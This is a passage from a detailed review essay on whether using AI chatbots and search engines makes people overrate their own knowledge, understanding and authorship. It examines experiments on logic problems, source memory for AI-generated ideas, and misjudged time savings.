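Searching again made no difference. The gap of 20 percentage points in predicted scores does not measure overconfidence, because nobody took the similar quiz and the higher predictions might have been accurate. The researchers could not randomly give people a feeling of knowing, and people who often have this feeling may really know more trivia.

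The lack of any effect of searching may be more informative. All the searchers in these studies had already tried to answer from memory and failed. If people become overconfident because searching spares them that failure, the procedure removed the cause before the search began. This would also explain why people in Ward's experiment became less confident when they had to write down their answers before using Google. This explanation is only an inference, because Lew and Flanagin had no group that searched without first trying to answer. By their calculations, however, both studies had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect.

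### Remembering an idea but not where it came from

The source monitoring framework is a theory of how people confuse the origins of their memories. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that memories typically carry no label saying where they came from, so people work out the source from features of the memory. If they remember how something looked and where they were at the time, they tend to conclude that they saw it. Memories of imagined things usually contain less of this detail and more traces of deliberate mental work.

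The method works most of the time, but the features overlap. After hearing a list of words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", people may remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening. People make more mistakes when the sources are similar, when they are distracted, or when they decide quickly and don't check.

Applied to AI, the framework suggests that someone who reads a chatbot's idea and copies it should usually remember where it came from, because the memory contains an image of text on a screen and little sign of effort. If she spends ten minutes rewording the idea and imagining how it would work, the memory will contain a lot of her own thinking, and she may later mistake the idea for her own. She could also make the opposite mistake and credit the chatbot with something she thought of herself.

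That opposite mistake helps distinguish source monitoring from the other explanations. If people include a tool's knowledge in their view of themselves, they should mostly err in their own favour, whereas poor memory for sources can cause errors in both directions. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) asked people whether they came up with each idea, and wrote each text, on their own or with AI, so their answers can reveal both kinds of error. Source monitoring alone also doesn't predict test scores, because a person may have learned an idea well and forgotten who told her.

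### Following an explanation and being able to give one

People also overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they wrote their explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

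Part of the reason may be that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who uses a zipper every day has good evidence that they can operate it, but may never have tested whether they can explain how its parts make it close.

The participants in the classic experiments had no outside help when they first rated themselves, so extending the illusion to AI requires assuming that a reader who finds each sentence of an explanation clear will think she could produce it herself. If so, her confidence should drop when she puts the text away and tries. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) found that students who used an ordinary chatbot believed they understood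 a lot but had the lowest measured learning. Perceived and actual understanding matched best in a version of the chatbot that had students explain things. This fits the illusion, but it fits the account based on failure equally well, because trying to explain something is also a way to discover that one can't.

The illusion cannot explain the main search results. It is weaker for facts, and Ward's participants answered factual trivia questions. In the experiments on explanations by Fisher and colleagues and by Eliseev and Marsh, the searchers and the comparison groups read the same texts. If reading a clear explanation makes people overconfident, it would have affected both groups and so would not explain the difference between them.

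### What should change with a chatbot?

Most of these experiments used search engines or no technology at all. The table's expectations about chatbots are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Relevant feature of a chatbot | Expected effect compared with a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting that one has a partner | It replies as a separate speaker | Weaker, because there is someone obvious to credit |
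| Ease mistaken for knowledge | It provides finished prose, with no need to choose between pages | Stronger |
| Not meeting one's own failure | It can do the whole task | Stronger, unless the user tries first |
| Losing track of the source | The user and the chatbot may rework the same text | Stronger for joint writing, perhaps weaker for a single question and answer |
| Following an explanation | It can rephrase the explanation until it seems clear | Stronger, unless the user has to explain it back |

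A reader who compares web pages may also find that two sites disagree about how tornadoes form, and so learn that the question is harder than she thought. She doesn't get that warning when a chatbot gives her a single coherent answer.

Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025), in *Mind or Machine?*, tested whether a visible partner affects how people rate their own cognitive abilities. In their first experiment, finding information with a search engine raised people's ratings of themselves, but finding it with a conversational digital agent did not. In the second, people who used a humanised agent may have rated themselves lower than people who used a less human one or who thought alone. These results are good evidence against assuming that the effects of search carry over to AI.

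However, Hamilton and colleagues studied people looking up information. Users can be confused about much more when a chatbot writes an essay or solves a set of equations for them. They might admit that the chatbot wrote the solution and still wrongly believe that they now understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay rather than an experiment, argues that such illusions will increase as outside information becomes easier to get, partly because people may trust a source's authority and mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

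A chatbot's tone may matter too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer AI explanations made them more confident in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that people's sense of their own understanding may rise in the same way, but the experiment didn't measure that. Another experiment that Koch cites did look at people's confidence in their own judgments, which followed the confidence an AI expressed. Search results have no comparable tone, though the pages they lead to often do.

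### The decoupling proposal

Koch tries to combine many of these ideas in a framework called AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling. It is a response to the popular claim that AI simply exaggerates the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Without AI, the quality of a person's work is a reasonable guide to her ability. With AI, she can produce much better work without understanding much more, and may judge herself by the work. Koch defines decoupling by three conditions, where Δ means the change that comes with using AI:

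1. ΔOutput ≫ ΔUnderstanding: the work improves much more than the person's understanding does.
2. ΔSelf-assessment ≈ ΔOutput: the person's opinion of herself rises about as much as the work improves.
3. ΔCalibration < 0, or no improvement: her confidence becomes a worse guide to her competence, or at least no better.

Koch presents the third condition as a result of the other two, but whether it follows depends on how people rated themselves at the start. Suppose a student can solve five problems out of ten alone. With a chatbot she solves nine, and her unaided score rises to six. Her output has risen by four and her understanding by one, so under the second condition her self-assessment also rises by four. If she first thought she could solve five, she now thinks nine, and her bias has grown from zero to +3. If she first thought three, she now thinks seven, and her bias has gone from −2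 to +1, which makes her estimate more accurate.

The framework synthesizes other people's studies, and Koch notes that the direct evidence comes mostly from logic problems, maths tutoring and surveys of knowledge workers. In the experiment that Koch treats as central, people overestimated their scores on problems they had solved with AI, but this doesn't show whether they also overestimated what they could do alone.

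The second condition is the easiest to test. Researchers could randomly give people a strong or a weak AI system for the same task, check that both groups learn equally little, and ask everyone to predict their score on a test without AI. If the people with the strong system produce much better work but predict the same scores, their self-assessment doesn't depend on the quality of their work, and the condition is false. Experiments by Hamilton and colleagues hint that this could happen, at least when people only look things up.

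Koch also makes three predictions. First, AI will often improve people's work more than their calibration. Second, explanations that are merely fluent will raise confidence more than calibration, while explanations that show users where their reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration. Third, systems built only to finish tasks will bring larger immediate gains but worse performance once people lose access to them. Large experiments would count against the second prediction if, for example, they found that merely fluent explanations improved calibration just as much, and against the third if they found that people trained with a task-finishing system did equally well without it.

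The first is harder to refute because of the word "often". Koch also allows for different outcomes depending on whether people base their confidence on the fluency of the output or on independent evidence, such as exam results and expertise. That is reasonable, but it means that a finding of no overconfidence can always be explained by good independent evidence. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure what people base their confidence on and predict who will become overconfident, both before the experiment.

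## Do people overrate their work while an AI is helping them?

People who solve problems with an AI system tend to overestimate how many they got right. But in the study that researchers and journalists cite most often, people who solved the same problems without AI overestimated their scores by about as much.

That study is also central to Koch's framework. The preprint by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, describes two experiments on joint scores. It later appeared in the February 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior* as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. The detailed figures come from the preprint. Koch and Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, both summarise the journal article, and their sample sizes and rounded results for the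 first experiment match the preprint.

### Twenty logic problems, with and without ChatGPT

In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States solved 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with GPT-4o in a chat window beside each problem. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem and could copy the whole question with a button. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved correctly using the AI. On average, they overestimated their scores by 3.52 problems, guessing 16.50 when they had solved 12.98.

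This experiment had no group without AI, so the researchers compared the scores with those of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems unaided in earlier research by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths. Those people averaged 9.45, and GPT-4o working alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. The participants in this experiment scored higher than the unaided group and slightly lower than GPT-4o alone.

For the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people to work with AI and 250 to work without it. They promised everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own performance, in case participants in the first experiment hadn't bothered to think about it. The table shows the results for the 452 people in the final analysis.

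| | With AI (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Average confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The AI users scored 3.60 points higher than the other group, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.51 points higher. Those estimates were badly wrong, but using AI doesn't seem to have made them any worse.

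The 9.71 may be a mistake, because the preprint also gives averages of 9.50 and 9.52 for the two subgroups that make up the group without AI. Those would put the group's overall average at 9.52 and its overestimate at 4.10. With either average, the overestimate was slightly larger without AI, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge.

The overestimate was 0.09 points smaller with AI. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistics, runs from about 0.9 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it makes a large one unlikely.

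The same goes for metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. People who used the chatbot had an AUC of 0.62, which is poor, since 0.5 is no better than chance. But people who relied on their own reasoning did about equally badly, so the low AUC isn't evidence that the chatbot impaired this ability.

### Could the comparison hide an effect?

This comparison needs caution because nobody could estimate more than 20. On average, the AI users could overestimate by at most 6.69 points and did so by 3.82, or 57% of the maximum. The others could overestimate by up to 10.29 points and did so by 38% of that. If overestimating is harder near the top of the scale, the AI users may have been more biased than the raw gap suggests. The researchers used a statistical model that partly accounts for this and still found no clear difference.

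Another problem is that the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without AI, but only 5 of the 250 who worked with it. Most of the 43 had finished too quickly. If people who rush judge their scores differently, the exclusions could have shifted the comparison, though it's hard to say in which direction.

Much of the coverage nevertheless presented the overestimate as an effect of AI. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release from a Finnish research institute, mentions that half of the participants worked without AI but not that this half also overestimated their scores. The headline of Live Science's *The more that people use AI* is about the effect of using AI more, which neither experiment tested. Dolan describes the comparison group and its Dunning-Kruger pattern but omits its average overestimate. Koch writes that the gap between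 actual and estimated performance "widens" with AI, but it did not widen in the second experiment.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a work retreat or a dinner party. In one experiment, they randomly assigned some of 300 people to receive AI advice. Those who received it were more confident in both the AI and themselves, and the random assignment makes it reasonable to say that the advice caused this. The added confidence is a mistake only if the plans did not improve to match, and the evidence on that is mixed. People who chose to get advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they missed key information because they did not check the AI's text thoroughly.

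Participants in these experiments answered the question "How confident were you in planning this event?", and they could reasonably have done so with the AI's help in mind. A higher rating therefore doesn't show that they thought they could plan the next event alone.

*Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* conflicts more directly with the logic experiment. It reports on people who made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for their memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who had no support. In the logic experiment, a rough calculation suggests that confidence was closer to accuracy with AI than without it. With AI, average confidence was about 85 and accuracy was 67%, a gap of 18 points. Without AI, they were about 75 and 49%, a gap of around 27. (The slider did not measure confidence as a percentage chance of being right,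 so these gaps are approximate.) The effect of AI on calibration may well depend on the task and on which parts of it the AI takes over.

### Separating bias from noise

Average overestimates don't explain why low scorers usually overestimate more than high scorers. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for two possible causes. It works as follows:

1. Each person has a skill level θ, which determines her chance of solving a problem. A skill level of 0 means a 50% chance.
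2. Everyone in a group misperceives their skill by the same amount b, the bias. If b is positive, people think they are more skilled than they are.
3. The model then divides the result by σ, the noise. If σ is 1, this changes nothing. If σ is greater than 1, it pulls everyone's perceived skill towards the middle, so weak and strong solvers give more similar estimates than they should.
4. The result determines how many problems the person thinks she solved.

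In symbols, with Φ again standing for the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\text{expected score} = 20\,\Phi(\theta) \qquad \text{expected estimate} = 20\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

The model also treats an estimate of 20 as "20 or more", because the scale does not let people go higher.

In the second experiment, the model's central estimates were a bias of 0.63 and noise of 1.13 with AI, and a bias of 0.75 and noise of 1.53 without it. With these values, the formula gives the following estimates for people at three levels.

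| Expected score | Expected estimate with AI | Expected estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 18.1 | 17.0 |

Without AI, the overestimate falls from 5.4 points for the weakest person to 1.0 for the strongest. With AI, the drop is smaller, from 4.7 to 2.1.

The bias parameter is a second test of whether AI makes people more overconfident, and it accounts for the scale's upper limit. The AI users' bias was larger than the other group's in only 18% of the model's simulated draws, so there is no sign that AI increased bias.

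The first experiment had a different result. The AI users had a bias of 0.45, about double the 0.23 of the earlier sample, and their bias was larger in 99% of the draws. This is the best evidence in the preprint for an effect of AI. But the two groups without AI had biases of 0.23 and 0.75, a gap more than twice as large as the one between the AI users and the earlier sample. Differences in recruitment or incentives could therefore explain the whole result. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to lower precision in the smaller second experiment. Still, a comparison within one experiment is more trustworthy than one with data that other researchers collected years before.

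### Why the Dunning-Kruger pattern flattened

In this model, a true Dunning-Kruger effect requires both a positive bias and noise greater than 1. The groups without AI met both conditions. The AI users had a positive bias, but their noise was 1.01 in the first experiment and 1.13 in the second. The researchers could not distinguish either value from 1, so they concluded that the effect had disappeared. But in the second experiment, the plausible range for the AI users' noise was 0.93 to 1.36, so a weak version of the effect would also fit the data.

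The raw results certainly don't show everyone overestimating by the same amount. These are the figures for the first experiment, in which everybody used AI:

| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.82 | 15.34 | 4.52 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.39 | 3.39 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.40 | 2.40 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.68 | 1.68 |

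Dolan writes that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts, but the lowest group's overestimate was more than twice the highest group's. In the second experiment, the difference between the lowest and highest quarters was 0.73 standard deviations with AI, about half the 1.42 without it.

The table also suggests why. No participant scored above 16, and more than half scored 14, 15 or 16, close to what GPT-4o achieves alone. About three quarters of their 11,944 messages copied the question exactly or nearly so. When most people submit the same chatbot's answers, good and poor reasoners get similar scores and have similar grounds for judging how they did. Koch gives much the same explanation, adding that even weak users see high-quality output and gain confidence from it.

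The preprint's correlations and standard deviations let us estimate how much the narrower range of scores matters. In the second experiment, overestimation was lower by about 0.56 points for each additional problem a person solved with AI and 0.71 points without it, so the slope was about a fifth shallower with AI. The standard deviation of scores shrank by more, about a third, from 3.59 without AI to 2.44 with it. The flattening therefore seems to come more from scores moving closer together than from any change in how well people's estimates track their scores.

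Some psychologists think that the Dunning-Kruger pattern is largely a statistical artefact. If everyone estimates their score at 14, a person who got 8 overestimates by six points and a person who got 16 underestimates by two, although neither has more insight than the other. If an AI then lifts the first person's score to 13, her overestimate drops to one point without her learning anything about herself. Fernandes and colleagues use a model that reduces this problem, but they caution that AI may have left people "equally skilled yet unaware" instead of removing the effect.

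### AI literacy

The participants who used AI also completed an AI literacy questionnaire, rating their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their skill in applying it. Those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

That relationship is weak and accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. Someone whose self-rated technical understanding is one standard deviation above average would, on average, overestimate by an extra 0.7 or 0.8 points out of 20. The correlations for critical appraisal were weaker (0.10 and 0.14), and those for practical application were too small to distinguish from zero. None of the three ratings was clearly related to how many problems people got right.

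HIIT quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data don't show that one causes the other. The questionnaire measures what people think they know about AI, so people who generally think highly of themselves may rate themselves highly both on the questionnaire and when estimating their scores. The researchers could have checked this by looking for the same correlation among people who worked without AI, but they did not give that group the questionnaire. Nobody tested whether teaching people about AI changes how they judge themselves, either.

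### What the AI users thought they could do alone

In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many problems they would solve *without* AI. Their average estimate was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it.

After working through 20 problems with a chatbot, these people believed they had got 16.50 right, but they credited the AI with about five of those answers. They did not raise their estimates of what they could do alone, as would be expected if they had taken the score as evidence of their own ability. This fits poorly with the idea that people count a tool's success as their own. It also counts against Koch's proposal that self-assessment rises about as much as output does, at least if self-assessment means what people think they can do unaided.

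The evidence isn't conclusive, because a stable average can hide individual changes in opposite directions. Working through 20 hard problems might also have lowered people's opinion of themselves, and the AI could have prevented that drop. A group that answered both questions but solved the problems without AI would have helped to settle this. Nobody took a test without AI, so we don't know whether the participants' average estimate of 11.6 was accurate. If they were like the earlier sample, who averaged 9.45, they overestimated their unaided performance by about two points, but they were already doing so before they used the chatbot.

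Participants also overestimated how well the AI would do on its own. After the task, their average estimate was that it would have solved 17.74 problems, about four more than it did. The spread of the answers shows that some people entered impossible numbers above 20, but the averages were also around 18 in the two score groups with no sign of such entries.

The two groups in the second experiment may therefore have overestimated their scores for different reasons, though the gap is nearly four points in both. People working alone overrate their own reasoning, while people who copy the chatbot's answers may mostly be overrating the chatbot rather than themselves.

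### The error depends on the AI

If users' joint scores mostly reflect the chatbot's ability, then so does the error in their estimates. Consider someone who estimates 17 out of 20:

- With GPT-4o, she gets about 13 right, so her estimate is 4 points too high.
- With an AI that gets her to 17, it is exactly right.
- With an AI that gets her to 20, it is 3 points too low.

The last case is hypothetical, but the GPT-4o version in these experiments dates from May 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Users of a stronger model might raise their estimates of their work. If they didn't, they would go from overconfident to underconfident because the AI had improved, even if their own reasoning ability and their opinion of it stayed the same. We therefore can't judge how well people know themselves from an overestimated joint score unless we also know how good the AI was and what they believed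 about it.

### When the AI is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the opposite extreme, an AI that gets almost everything wrong, in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer. Participants could decline to answer any question.

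Without AI, people in the first two experiments gave no answer to 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could ask the AI for advice, those figures fell to 6% and 3%. The three later experiments also included groups who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
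|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Access to AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence when money was at stake and multiplied it by about two and a half when it wasn't, but it made them much less accurate. People without AI had an average confidence of about 30 and got 28% right, a close match if the confidence scale is read as a percentage. People with AI had an average confidence of 76 and got 10% right. With money at stake, these results imply an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with 8 cents without it.

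AI clearly increased overconfidence in the answers here. But the size of the increase depends on the researchers' choice of a failing AI, just as the error in the logic experiments depended on the use of GPT-4o. If the advice had been right three times out of four, a confidence of 76 would have been about right. Stronger models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

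Participants also rated their confidence in an answer, not in their own knowledge. The question was "How confident are you about your answer?" Someone who has never seen *Bend It Like Beckham* can be sure of the uniform's colour because a chatbot has just told her, and still admit that she didn't know it a minute ago. Nobody asked the participants whether they had known the answers themselves or how they would do on similar questions without help. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their results to the finding that internet searches inflate people's self-assessed knowledge, but their experiments measured only confidence in the answers.

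The experiments show that some people gave up knowledge they had. AI users answered more questions but got fewer right, so at least some must have replaced a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, with the AI's wrong one. Whether they had asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of questions people left unanswered still fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

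Incentives helped somewhat. In the third experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and gave more right answers. In the fourth, where a reminder of the stakes accompanied every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people with the same incentive but no AI.

### Misjudging the time and effort that AI saves

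People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Two papers from 2026, by the same seven researchers, cover 24 short tasks such as naming Olympic medalists or finding spelling errors. In both, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and other people did them.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a study of 1,237 participants, supports its hypothesis that people misjudge how long tasks will take with AI more than how long they will take alone. Tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than people had predicted, while predictions for working alone were accurate on average. AI made the harder tasks about 26 seconds faster and the easy ones no faster. People still found the work less effortful with AI, which may be one reason they expect it to be quicker. Neither how often people used AI nor their attitude towards it predicted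 the size of the error.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people in total. The second compared predictions with results for time and effort.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
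| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

People overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them, but for different reasons. They overestimated the time savings because they underestimated how long it takes to use the AI. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than reading and processing the response, and on easy tasks people were 10 seconds slower with AI than without it. They accurately predicted the effort of doing the tasks with AI but overestimated how hard the tasks would be to do alone, which is, if anything, a lack of confidence in themselves.

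The predictions and the results came from different people, so these studies can show that the averages don't match, but not how wrong any individual was. The people making predictions had only read the tasks, whereas Fernandes and colleagues asked people about work they had just finished. Someone who has just spent a minute and a half on a task with a chatbot might give a more realistic figure than someone who has only read it.

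The third study, by Yu and colleagues, provides some evidence on that point. Participants did two tasks, either alone or with AI, and then chose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that the easy tasks would be faster without it.

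## Do people take an AI's ideas and text for their own?

People who work with a chatbot often misremember later which ideas were theirs, crediting themselves with some of the chatbot's ideas and the chatbot with some of their own. But when researchers ask right after the work, people who used AI tend to claim less of the result as their own than people who didn't.

Suppose a manager builds a presentation around an idea that a chatbot suggested. She might forget where the idea came from and sincerely believe she thought of it, which is an error of memory. She might remember the source but put only her own name on the slides, which may be dishonest but involves no false belief about who did what. Or she might conclude that she is good at coming up with ideas. This is a judgment of her ability, and it could be wrong even if she remembers exactly what the chatbot contributed.

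### Whose idea was it?

The main evidence on forgetting comes from *The AI Memory Gap*, an experiment by Tim Zindulka and four colleagues with 184 people in the United States and Britain. Participants entered five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, using one to three keywords per idea. They did half of the problems alone and half with a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini. Then they wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again sometimes alone and sometimes with the chatbot.

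When participants were supposed to use the chatbot, the software only let them paste its text and delete parts of it. When they were supposed to work alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. They did not see the original keywords again. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea behind it on their own or with AI, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often they were right. Random guessing would give 50%.

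| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI had supplied an idea and people had written the sentence themselves, they credited themselves with the idea 62% of the time, which is worse than chance. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

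In mixed work, people called the idea their own 62% of the time when it was the AI's and 64% of the time when it was theirs, so their answers were almost useless for telling the two apart. Across all four rows, who wrote the sentence affected their answers about the idea roughly as much as who had the idea did.

The errors about ideas did favour the participants. On average across the rows, they claimed about 40% of the AI's ideas as their own and credited the AI with about 20% of theirs. With sentences, both kinds of error occurred about 15% of the time. The results look more like the confusion that the source monitoring framework predicts, since writing up an AI's idea leaves a memory of one's own effort. If people simply came to see a tool's contributions as part of themselves, they should have claimed too many sentences as well.

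### What people do when they can't remember

Someone who has forgotten the source still has to choose an answer, and half the time a random guess will be right. To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues used a model with these steps:

1. The person recognises a sentence she worked on with probability *d*, which was 86% for both ideas and sentences.
2. If she recognises it, she remembers the source with probability *s*.
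3. If she doesn't remember the source, she guesses "with AI" with probability *β* and "on my own" otherwise.

Once she has recognised the sentence, her chances of giving the right source are:

$$P(\text{right, if AI helped}) = s + (1-s)\,\beta \qquad P(\text{right, if she worked alone}) = s + (1-s)(1-\beta)$$

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the researchers' estimates of *s* and *β*.

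| | Remembers the source (*s*) | Guesses "with AI" (*β*) | Right if AI helped | Right if she worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 39% | 43% | 65% | 74% |
| Sentences | 62% | 60% | 85% | 77% |

People remembered the source of a sentence much more often than the source of an idea, probably in part because they had the sentence in front of them. When they couldn't remember, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people feel an idea is their own when they have thought about it, while a smoothly written sentence reminds them of a chatbot. Many participants (58%) said writing style sometimes helped them decide.

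These leanings are modest and can't explain the worst result. The model predicts that people will correctly identify the source of 65% of the AI's ideas, but they did so for only 38% when they had written the sentence themselves. The model uses one guessing rate for all ideas, but participants seem to have guessed differently depending on the sentence. A participant who recognised her own style probably assumed the idea was hers too. The researchers acknowledge that the model misses some of the connections between answers and describe its estimates as averages.

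### Confidence in the wrong source

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. These are the ratings for their answers about ideas:

| Idea from | Sentence from | Average confidence | Extra confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 85.2 | 10.6 |
| AI | Person | 80.0 | 0.8 |
| Person | AI | 80.3 | 1.7 |
| AI | AI | 78.9 | 5.0 |

When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, accuracy dropped by 55 points but confidence dropped by only about five. In both kinds of mixed work, people were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so rechecking the answers they felt least sure of would not have helped them find their mistakes. Their confidence about the sources of sentences was more useful, because it was between 5 and 11 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in all four situations.

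At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, their estimates were 12% higher than their scores for ideas and 6% higher for sentences. The comparison is rough because the scores also included points for rejecting the 20 unfamiliar sentences, while the estimates covered only sources.

None of this shows that AI is worse for memory than a human partner. Zindulka and colleagues had no group that worked with a person, and they cite earlier experiments in which people unknowingly claimed other people's ideas after brainstorming or solving puzzles together. Their participants also couldn't type over the AI's text. In ordinary writing, people can rework a chatbot's sentences until they no longer look like a chatbot's, which might make the source even harder to remember.

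These mistakes matter when someone has to disclose how they used AI. Publishers and courts sometimes require disclosure long after the work is finished, and a person relying on memory could give a wrong answer in good faith, including by crediting AI with their own idea.

### How much of the code is mine?

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had computer science students at the University of New South Wales solve three introductory C programming problems and asked them about ownership immediately afterward, before they had time to forget. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off.

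| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Share of the code they called their own | 45% | 81% |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| Score on a recall quiz, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Score on the same quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT users handed in better code than the Google users but were much less likely to claim sole authorship. Only two of the 29 did so, compared with half of the Google users, and 11 said that ChatGPT was a co-author or the main author.

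Bergh and Vassar did not measure how much of the code each student had written, so their study can't establish whether 45% is too much. They observed that 15 of the ChatGPT users pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. If the first 15 had written nothing and the other 14 everything, the true average would be 48%. The students' claims seem plausible on average by this rough calculation, but individual students may still have claimed too much or too little.

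The recall quiz had ten questions about programming concepts and details of the solutions, which the students answered without seeing their code. Right after the session, 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users accurately remembered a line they had submitted, compared with 22 of the 26 Google users. Two days later, 12 ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with one Google user. The ChatGPT users already had lower quiz scores at the end of the session, and the gap did not clearly grow afterwards, so they seem to have taken in less rather than forgotten faster. They had also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24 for the Google users.

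These students knew that much of the code wasn't theirs even though they remembered little of it. This is compatible with *The AI Memory Gap*, because a student who has just pasted in a whole solution can easily say where it came from, but may find it harder to say a week later which of 40 small ideas were hers. Bergh and Vassar repeated the recall questions after 48 hours but not the ownership question, so their study can't show whether students claim more of the code as their memory of the session fades.

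Other students claimed even less of the work as their own when AI did more of it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose AI agents wrote a program's specification and code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and 42% attributed at most a tenth of it to themselves. The median student had read 30% of the code before committing it. About half felt responsible for its defects, including six students who could not have modified the code without the agent.

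Students who were more confident in their programming felt more ownership of the code, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.60. The survey can't show why. Confident programmers may have contributed more, or may think well of themselves in general. The most relevant possibility here is that feeling the code was theirs made them more confident, but a correlation from a single survey is weak evidence for that.

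### Signing what an AI wrote

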